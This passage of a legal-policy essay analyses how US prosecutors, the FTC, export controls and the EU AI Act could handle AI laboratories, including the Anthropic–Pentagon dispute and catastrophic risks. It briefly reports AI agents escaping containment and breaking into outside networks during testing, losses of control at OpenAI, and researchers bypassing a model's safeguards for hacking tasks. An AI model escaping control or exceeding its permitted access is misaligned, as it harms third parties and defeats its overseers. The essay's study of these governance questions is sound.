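The reporting promise falls between these two, and its legitimacy depends heavily on which incidents it covers. As worded, it covers any agent incident. A laboratory that learned on Monday that its agent was inside a rival's network could let it run until Wednesday, report it, and escape charges, which comes close to a license to hack. DOJ could exclude incidents that an employee intended or knowingly allowed to continue. But the hacking law punishes only intentional access, so the promise would then excuse almost nothing that was a crime. It would still reassure engineers who aren't sure what the law prohibits, and Price would have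 little reason to object.

The example raises no such problem, because DOJ would be enforcing the law. Price defends this sort of case-by-case judgment. Andrias's concern about secrecy applies more strongly here, since a prosecutor who charges one laboratory never has to explain publicly why they did not charge the other three.

### Lawmaking by settlement

Critics speak of "regulation by enforcement" when an agency makes policy by bringing cases instead of writing rules. Roberta Karmel, a former SEC commissioner, made this complaint in *Regulation by Prosecution* (1982), and crypto companies repeated it against the Biden-era SEC. An agency that writes a rule must take public comments and give reasons that a court can check, but it can bring a case without doing either. Most defendants settle, and their competitors then study the settlement to learn what the government expects, although no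 judge has ruled on the theory behind it.

The FTC did much of its privacy work this way. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) found that privacy lawyers read the agency's settlements much as they read court decisions. Solove and Hartzog thought the results were mostly good. In *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, Hurwitz (2016) objected that judges make common law after hearing both sides, whereas a settlement shows only what one company agreed to.

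A company may agree to a lot in a settlement even when it thinks the government is wrong. Suppose a laboratory believes it has an 80 percent chance of beating a hacking charge, and a conviction would cost it $200 million. Its expected loss from the verdict is $40 million. Two years under indictment would cost it another $100 million in lost customers, whatever the verdict. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $140 million to settle a case it would probably win.

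Defenders reply that the agencies are applying standards Congress wrote. Congress made Section 5 of the FTC Act broad because it thought it could not list every unfair practice in advance, and the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that an agency may develop its policy through cases as well as rules. When the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham over its data security, Wyndham argued that the agency had never told it what security it needed. The appeals court said that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct might violate the statute, and that it surely had such notice after the second break-in. A court would probably also find that an AI laboratory had fair notice if its agents had already escaped several times.

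Whether this reply succeeds against the example depends on who brings the case. If the FTC sued one laboratory over careless testing, it would be weighing costs and benefits as Congress instructed, and the other three could fairly take the hint. If DOJ charged the same laboratory with hacking because its staff had been reckless, it would be adding something Congress left out, since the law requires intentional access. A judge would probably throw the charge out. A laboratory that settled would never get that far, and the others would then be following a rule that neither Congress nor a court had approved. (Attorney General Blanche's December 2026 guidance makes such a case less likely.)

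A similar complaint could be made about the reporting promise. No federal statute requires laboratories to report agent incidents within 72 hours, but a careful laboratory would treat the deadline as binding, and DOJ would have set it without asking for comments.

People who would prefer a rule can petition an agency for one. In *Heckler*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether courts can review an agency's refusal to write rules, and in 2007 it held that they can, though very deferentially. The crypto exchange Coinbase used this route against the SEC, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to explain properly why it would not write rules for digital assets. A laboratory or a safety group could petition the FTC for a rule on containing AI agents and challenge a badly explained refusal in court, but neither could bring such a challenge to a decision not to sue.

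### Choosing one laboratory out of four

If DOJ charged one laboratory as an example, that laboratory would certainly object that prosecutors had not charged the others. Such claims of selective prosecution almost never succeed.

The Supreme Court set the standard for claims of selective prosecution in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). A defendant has to prove that the government treated similar people differently and did so for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. To obtain the government's documents, the defendant first needs credible evidence of different treatment. In *Armstrong*, Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses in Los Angeles suspected that federal prosecutors were choosing cases by race. They asked for the government's files after showing that the defendant had been Black in all 24 of the crack cases that the local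 federal defender's office closed in 1991. The Court refused the request because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

An AI laboratory would find comparable cases more easily than the Los Angeles defendants did, because its competitors announced their own incidents. But prosecutors could point to differences between the incidents, such as how many agents took part.

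The laboratory would also need evidence that prosecutors chose it for a forbidden reason. Wanting to frighten its competitors isn't forbidden, since DOJ lists deterrence among its reasons to prosecute. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court gave the example of a police officer who stops one of many speeding drivers on a busy highway. The driver has no constitutional complaint, even if the officer can't say why he chose that car.

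An AI company claiming that it was singled out for a forbidden reason would most likely allege retaliation for its opinions, and *Wayte v. United States* (1985) shows how hard that is to prove. In the early 1980s the government charged a few of the several hundred thousand young men who had not registered for the draft, choosing from those who had written in to say they were refusing or whom other people had reported. David Wayte, one of the letter writers, argued that the government was punishing protest. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he had to show that officials prosecuted him for protesting, not just that they knew their method would catch protesters.

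Under that reasoning, DOJ could probably limit charges to laboratories that had published their own incident reports, since those cases are the easiest to find. Other laboratories would learn not to disclose incidents. The reporting promise would encourage them to disclose, so DOJ would have trouble pursuing both policies if it wanted to know about incidents.

Suing for damages afterward is no easier. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Court held that someone who claims officials induced a prosecution in retaliation for speech must prove the charge lacked probable cause. A laboratory would therefore lose this claim if there was probable cause to charge it, even if the officials acted out of spite.

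DOJ's own handbook forbids prosecutors to consider a person's political associations, activities or beliefs, but a defendant can't enforce that in court.

### Threats and offers

Officials can also put pressure on a company without charging it. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because a regulator may not use her enforcement power to suppress speech she dislikes, even through a third party. (An appeals court later found that Vullo was not personally liable, since the law had not been clear enough in 2018.)

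Vullo's alleged coercion included an offer of leniency, so the decision limits promises as well as threats. DOJ may promise not to charge laboratories that report incidents, since that condition concerns the incidents. It could not also require them to stop campaigning for AI regulation. Officials seldom put such a condition in writing, and a company that accepted it would have good reason not to disclose it.

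### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented claim that the federal government punished an AI company for its opinions concerns military contracts, but the President threatened prosecution during the dispute.

The facts come mainly from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California whose title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and its chief executive, Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

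The next day the President ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He wrote that if the company did not help with the phase-out, he would use his full powers, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow". Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under a law that Congress wrote to address sabotage by adversaries, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within days, agencies with no part in the dispute, including the SEC, cut off access to Anthropic's products. The SEC later received the company's application to sell shares to the public, but no public evidence suggests that its staff treated that filing differently.

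Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed.

On 27 August, the California judge ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, finding that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of the company for criticizing them. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody called the company a risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any comparable model.

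On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. According to the opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term. The dissenting judge did not reach the speech question because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation.

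Both courts relied on the order of events, but that can't really settle the matter because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the criticism. The legal tests matter more. The California judge required the government to show that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused quietly, and found that it had not shown this. The Washington majority looked for a cause, found an ordinary one in the contract dispute, and gave little weight to Hegseth's insults.

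A laboratory that DOJ chose as its example would face the same difficulty. Because it would have had an agent incident, prosecutors would always have a reason to act that was unrelated to its opinions, and under the Washington majority's approach that reason would usually be enough. The laboratory would have a better chance under the California approach if officials had publicly complained about its attitude, but a criminal defendant would still have to satisfy *Armstrong*.

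Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The threat of criminal consequences does not appear to have led to any charge.

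### Favors are harder to catch

The court record also contains a claim of favoritism. On the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, as OpenAI was announcing its own deal to supply the military, Amodei wrote to his staff that the government disfavored the company for not supporting the President, for supporting AI regulation, and for keeping to its red lines. This was an angry competitor's view, and the California court made no finding that OpenAI's contract was a reward. DOJ's support for xAI in the Colorado and Minnesota lawsuits could also look like a favor, but its arguments would have helped any company those laws cover.

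A company can go to court when the government punishes it, as Anthropic did, but when the government spares a company, nobody inside it has reason to complain, and its rivals and victims cannot make prosecutors bring a case. In *Heckler*, Justice Brennan wrote that courts could still review a refusal to enforce the law in return for a bribe. Someone with standing to sue would first have to find out about the bribe.

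This is the best argument against Price's preference for deciding case by case. If DOJ judged each incident separately and explained nothing, it could reserve leniency for laboratories it favored, which would be harder if it had promised leniency to every laboratory that reported an incident. If it published its reasons each time it declined to charge a laboratory that had come forward, outsiders could compare the cases.

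## Can enforcement policy reach catastrophic risks?

Prosecutors and regulators can act only against conduct that a law already covers, and no U.S. federal law forbids a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. If a laboratory lied about the danger, several agencies could bring a case. If it was only careless, the government would struggle to act before somebody got hurt, and afterward no fine could match the damage from the worst accidents. The European Union has had stronger powers over the most advanced models since August 2026. In June 2026, U.S. officials used export controls to take a leading model offline, without any public rules for doing so.

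The risks in question are:

- Mass-casualty misuse: somebody uses a model to help kill many people, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.
- Loss of control: an AI system pursues something its operators don't want, and they can't stop it.
- Theft: somebody copies a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can then run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

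*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report also counts "systemic" risks such as mass job losses. Those matter too, but they rarely involve a chargeable violation.

### A laboratory skips a promised test

Suppose an AI company promises in its published safety framework to test, before each release, whether the new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch, the test would take two weeks, and the chief executive approves the release without it. The company's website still says it tests every model. Its customers include banks and a federal agency. The model could give an amateur a lot of help, but nobody has asked it to, and nobody at the company knows it could.

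The CFAA is irrelevant because nobody entered a computer without permission.

The federal weapons statutes would be hard to apply to the laboratory because they require knowledge or intent, and it has no user in mind who is planning a weapon. It is a crime to knowingly develop a biological weapon or knowingly help a foreign state or an organization do so. It is also a crime to teach somebody how to make a weapon of mass destruction, if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner is planning one. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of what the government could do without new legislation, puts the biological and chemical weapons acts among the less promising options. The laboratory would be in much more legal danger if its own monitoring had flagged a customer who was plainly building a weapon and it had kept serving that customer.

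Wire fraud is a better fit. It means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying. A broken promise is not fraud if the company meant to keep it when it made it. But it could be fraud if, after the release, a sales manager who knows about the skipped test tells a bank that the model passed it, and the bank signs a contract. The company might argue that the bank got a model that works well. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had won public contracts by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions without requiring proof that the contractor meant to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie was important to the bank.

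The FTC would not have to prove a deliberate lie. After the White House commitments of July 2023, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the promise to test models was specific enough to enforce at once. The FTC had already sued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs. In the example, the statement on the website is already false, so the FTC would not have to rely on a broken promise about the future.

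If the laboratory took that statement down, the FTC would have to argue that releasing the model untested was unfair. The unfairness test covers injury that has not happened but is "likely", and a catastrophic risk may be too improbable to qualify. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model to start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year, and few people would defend a product that reliably killed that many. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, the FTC said that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if the chance of it is low. The appeals court that later threw out the FTC's order disagreed in a preliminary ruling, saying it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. If other judges took that view, the unfairness test would miss most catastrophic risks, since nearly all of them are improbable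 in any given year.

The FTC would also need evidence of the danger. Because the laboratory never ran the test, a subpoena of its files would turn up no bad result. The FTC could test the released model itself or hire someone to, but it would need to know what to look for.

If a laboratory skips a biological test on a model it sells to a federal agency, that sale could be its biggest legal problem. Under the False Claims Act, a company that bills the government on false pretenses, knowingly or with reckless disregard of the truth, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. DOJ said the company's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. If the contract required the biological test, the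 laboratory would be in a similar position. An engineer who knew about the skipped test could sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The case would be weaker if the agency learned about the missing test and kept paying, because the Supreme Court applies a strict standard of materiality.

| Authority | What the government would need | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Access to a computer without permission | Nothing here |
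| Weapons statutes | Staff who knew about a particular plan | Prison, up to life for biological weapons |
| Wire fraud | A deliberate lie told to get customers' money | Up to 20 years in prison; for the company, a fine and up to five years of court supervision |
| Section 5, deception | A misleading claim that matters to customers | An order, with no fine for a first breach |
| Section 5, unfairness | Proof that injury is "likely" | The same |
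| Securities fraud | A false statement to investors about the test | Fines, and bans on serving as an officer of a public company |
| False Claims Act | A government contract that depended on the test | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties |

The chief executive's decision does not appear in the middle column. Apart from an unfairness case, which the government would probably lose, every legal theory that might work depends on what someone said about the test and to whom. A laboratory that released the same model without promising or telling anyone anything would be safe from almost all of them. California's SB 53 comes closer to regulating the decision itself, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the model earned $20 million a day, two weeks of testing would delay $280 million in sales.

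An FTC order could require the laboratory to run the test. The FTC could also ask a judge to stop sales in the meantime, but it would have to persuade the judge that the law was probably on its side. Without an injunction, the model would stay on the market during the investigation, which could easily continue until after the model had been retired.

The government would have an even weaker case against the laboratory if it had skipped a security review and thieves had then stolen the weights. DOJ would treat the laboratory as the victim and pursue the thieves. The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham over security failures that let hackers steal its guests' card details. Here the thieves would have taken the laboratory's own property, and the FTC would have to argue that the laboratory was responsible for whatever they later did with it. For loss of control, the government would face the same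 difficulty proving intent that makes a hacking charge over the 2026 agent incidents so unlikely.

### Punishment comes too late and is too small

Most of these laws apply only if something has already happened and somebody knew about it. That works for ordinary crime because there are always future offenders to deter. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually responded to new technology after a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that a government could recover in the same way after losing control of an AI system more capable than people.

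Bigger penalties would not be enough to deter catastrophic harm, because a company can't lose more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the firm can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. A safeguard costing $20 billion a year that cut the chance to 0.5 percent would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year, so it would be worth its cost to society. But it would save the firm at most $5 billion a year, so a firm that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

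An enforcement priority cannot close this gap, because it only raises the probability of punishment, and the $10 billion figure is already based on certain punishment. If the firm has a 50 percent chance of escaping blame, its expected loss falls to $5 billion. The problem is worse for smaller companies, since a start-up worth $5 billion that could cause the same disaster has only $50 million a year at stake.

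(People at the firm may care for other reasons. They have reputations and families, and a big enough disaster would reach them too. But competition pushes the other way, and the managers who are most worried are not always the ones who decide.)

The United States had the same difficulty with nuclear power, where an accident could cost far more than a utility owns. Congress responded by requiring licenses for reactors and requiring plant owners to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, far less than a very bad accident could cost, so most of the safety comes from licensing and inspections.

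A company's assets do not limit penalties for taking a risk in the same way. The laboratory in the example would run its two-week test only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeded $280 million. With an 80 percent chance of detection, a $400 million penalty would be enough, and a large developer could pay that. But Congress would have to make skipping the test illegal and set a penalty of about that size.

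### The best case for enforcement

Enforcers can still do some useful things before a catastrophe, and supporters of the tool can point to evidence for each.

Enforcement is probably most useful for finding out what happened. AI companies treat their algorithms, data and internal decisions as trade secrets, but an agency's investigative powers can get past that secrecy, according to an article in Lawfare, a site on national security law. California's investigation, for example, revealed OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control. But the company refused to give full details, and an investigator has to suspect a company before sending it a subpoena. A company also can't hand over what it has never looked for, such as the break-ins that went unnoticed in Anthropic's test records. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called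 for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate.

A consent order can require a company to run tests and undergo outside audits for a long time, usually 20 years at the FTC. The government could use one to get nearly everything a safety regulator would ask for, without a new statute. But an order covers only the company that signed it, and the audits may not be very good. Under its 2012 order, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to check its privacy program. In 2017 the assessor reported that the program was working effectively, even though Facebook had discovered during the two years under review that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, which gave the assessor an incentive to please it. An AI laboratory's auditor would have the same incentive, and its job would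 be harder.

Leniency could encourage AI developers to report near misses early, so that engineers can learn from them. Aviation has used leniency this way since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that the pilot reports within ten days. The program has collected more than two million reports. It would be hard to copy for AI. Pilots value the waiver because they can be penalized for breaking many different rules. DOJ can forgive only crimes, and skipping a safety test or losing control of an AI agent for an hour probably isn't a crime.

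Prosecutors can also charge executives, whose prison terms don't depend on what the company owns. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees was tried after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore food warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that it was enough that he had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. Showing that he was powerless to prevent it would have been a defense. Park was fined $250, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two egg producers, a father and son, were each sentenced to three months in jail, although the government had not found that either knew the eggs were contaminated.

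That rule would change how an AI laboratory works. A chief executive who can go to prison without knowing about a problem has every reason to ask about it, whereas under the hacking law ignorance is an excellent defense. (It might also drive the more careful executives out of the business and leave the jobs to people who don't mind the risk.)

But *Park* depends on the food and drug law, which makes shipping contaminated food a crime even if nobody knew it was contaminated. Congress has passed nothing like it for AI. The strict liability that Paul Ohm proposed to the Senate would be a start, but it would not cover a skipped test that hurt nobody. For now, an AI executive risks prison mainly for personal dishonesty, such as lying to investors.

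### Voluntary access, and an order that was not voluntary

The alternative to punishing harm is to check models before release. The executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a voluntary version of this by giving the government 30-day early access. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their hacking abilities.

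The order rules out licensing, which the President could not have imposed by order anyway. According to a commentary in Just Security, a law and policy site, courts would have blocked a permit system with no plausible basis in a statute. Two years earlier, researchers at LawAI had similarly concluded that the government could not fully license AI hardware, training and release under existing law. They thought the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that Congress has to keep renewing, could at least be used to require companies to report, as President Biden's since-revoked AI order had done.

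The White House finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), even the threshold for coverage is classified. Curi reported some of the contents from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During review, the models must stay in high-security environments that keep detailed logs of who uses them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still secret. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

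The framework has some gaps as a check on catastrophic risks. The order's benchmark measures hacking, so a laboratory that skipped a biological test could pass the review. Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during internal testing, before any such review would have begun. Curi reports that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anybody can download. Developers cannot monitor or recall these models, and users can often remove the safeguards cheaply.

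Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power, export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do hacking tasks. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same things. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the source for these details, calls export controls a poor fit because they normally target a specific use, such as building a weapon.

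To get its model back, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. These terms resemble those of a consent order, but the government did not have to show that anyone at Anthropic had broken a law or that the model had harmed anyone. The FTC would have needed a legal theory, a complaint and a public comment period to get the same terms, whereas the Commerce Department got them privately in less than three weeks.

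Other companies noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, it was cleared for a broad release on 8 July. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also concluded that the "voluntary" testing program was really a preapproval regime. Both describe an effect that priority memos also have, in which companies change their behavior because they have seen what officials did to somebody else. Unlike with a priority memo, nobody outside the government knows what the standard is.

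The shutdown is the best American example of an enforcement choice that could prevent a catastrophe, and it took effect the same evening. But an administration can also use this power against a company it dislikes, and the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic. A proposal published by the Atlantic Council would have Congress keep the emergency power but require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. Requiring ongoing harm may be too strict for preventing catastrophes, since the skipped biological test has caused none. A finding of serious and imminent danger would cover that case.

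Export controls share a gap with the voluntary framework. They generally do not cover software published for anyone to use, so the Commerce Department probably could not have done the same to a model with open weights.

### What Brussels can do

Under the European Union's AI Act, a chief executive's decision to skip a safety test could itself be a violation. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and loss of control. If a laboratory sells a model in Europe without running the test, the European Commission can ask it to explain why, without having to find a customer who was misled.

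Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 as a sequence. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to comply or reduce the risk, and in the worst cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can order measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as the FTC does with a consent order.

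The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a laboratory can be fined for negligence alone. For a laboratory with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.8 billion. Delaying a release for two weeks to run a test would cost it $280 million, so running the test would be cheaper if it thought skipping the test carried at least a 16 percent chance of the maximum fine. The fine is far smaller than the harm a catastrophe would do, but it can still deter laboratories because it applies to skipping the test, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

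The European Commission also relies on enforcement discretion. It calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. It has also promised more trust to companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, and more requests for information to those that don't. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta did not. Companies can tell from this policy how much attention to expect, as they could from a DOJ memo.

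The effect of these powers depends on whether the Commission uses them, and it has had them for only four months. Christoph thinks the AI Office has too few staff and cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The agent incidents are its first serious test. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

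The AI Act may not cover the break-ins, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers were already disputing the law's reach when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the inquiry in October. If those lawyers are right, the EU can act on the untested model in the example once it is on sale, but has much less power over an agent that escapes before release. Loss of control would then be the risk that both systems reach least well, since a laboratory's most capable models are usually the ones it has not released yet.

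### Legal protection in exchange for audits

Some proposals would reward companies for submitting to checks instead of punishing them for failures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits (private claims for damages) over what their customers do with their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to keep them from loosening their standards to win business. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. As a small precedent, Ohio has since 2018 given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches.

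Suppose that all of the trillion-dollar firm's risk comes from misuse by customers, so that its expected loss from lawsuits is $10 billion a year. A certifier asks for a safeguard that costs $8 billion a year and halves the risk. Without certification, the firm would not buy the safeguard, because it would reduce the expected loss by only $5 billion. With certification, the firm pays $8 billion and avoids the whole $10 billion loss, so it joins, and the world avoids $50 billion of expected harm. If the certifier asks for the $20 billion safeguard, the firm stays out. An optional scheme can therefore lead a company to take more care than lawsuits would, but the company will spend only up to the expected lawsuit losses it avoids, and the judgment-proof problem keeps those losses low.

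Victims of a disaster would lose their claim to the firm's $1 trillion and would have to hope that the certifier had done its job. The protection from lawsuits in Ball's scheme covers only misuse by customers, so a developer whose own agents broke into a hospital would still face suits. That seems right, but it means the scheme gives companies less reason to work on loss of control.

DOJ can promise not to prosecute laboratories that pass an audit, but only Congress or a state can take away a victim's right to sue. Since a careless laboratory has little reason to fear a federal charge today, DOJ's promise alone would not persuade it to spend much on passing an audit.
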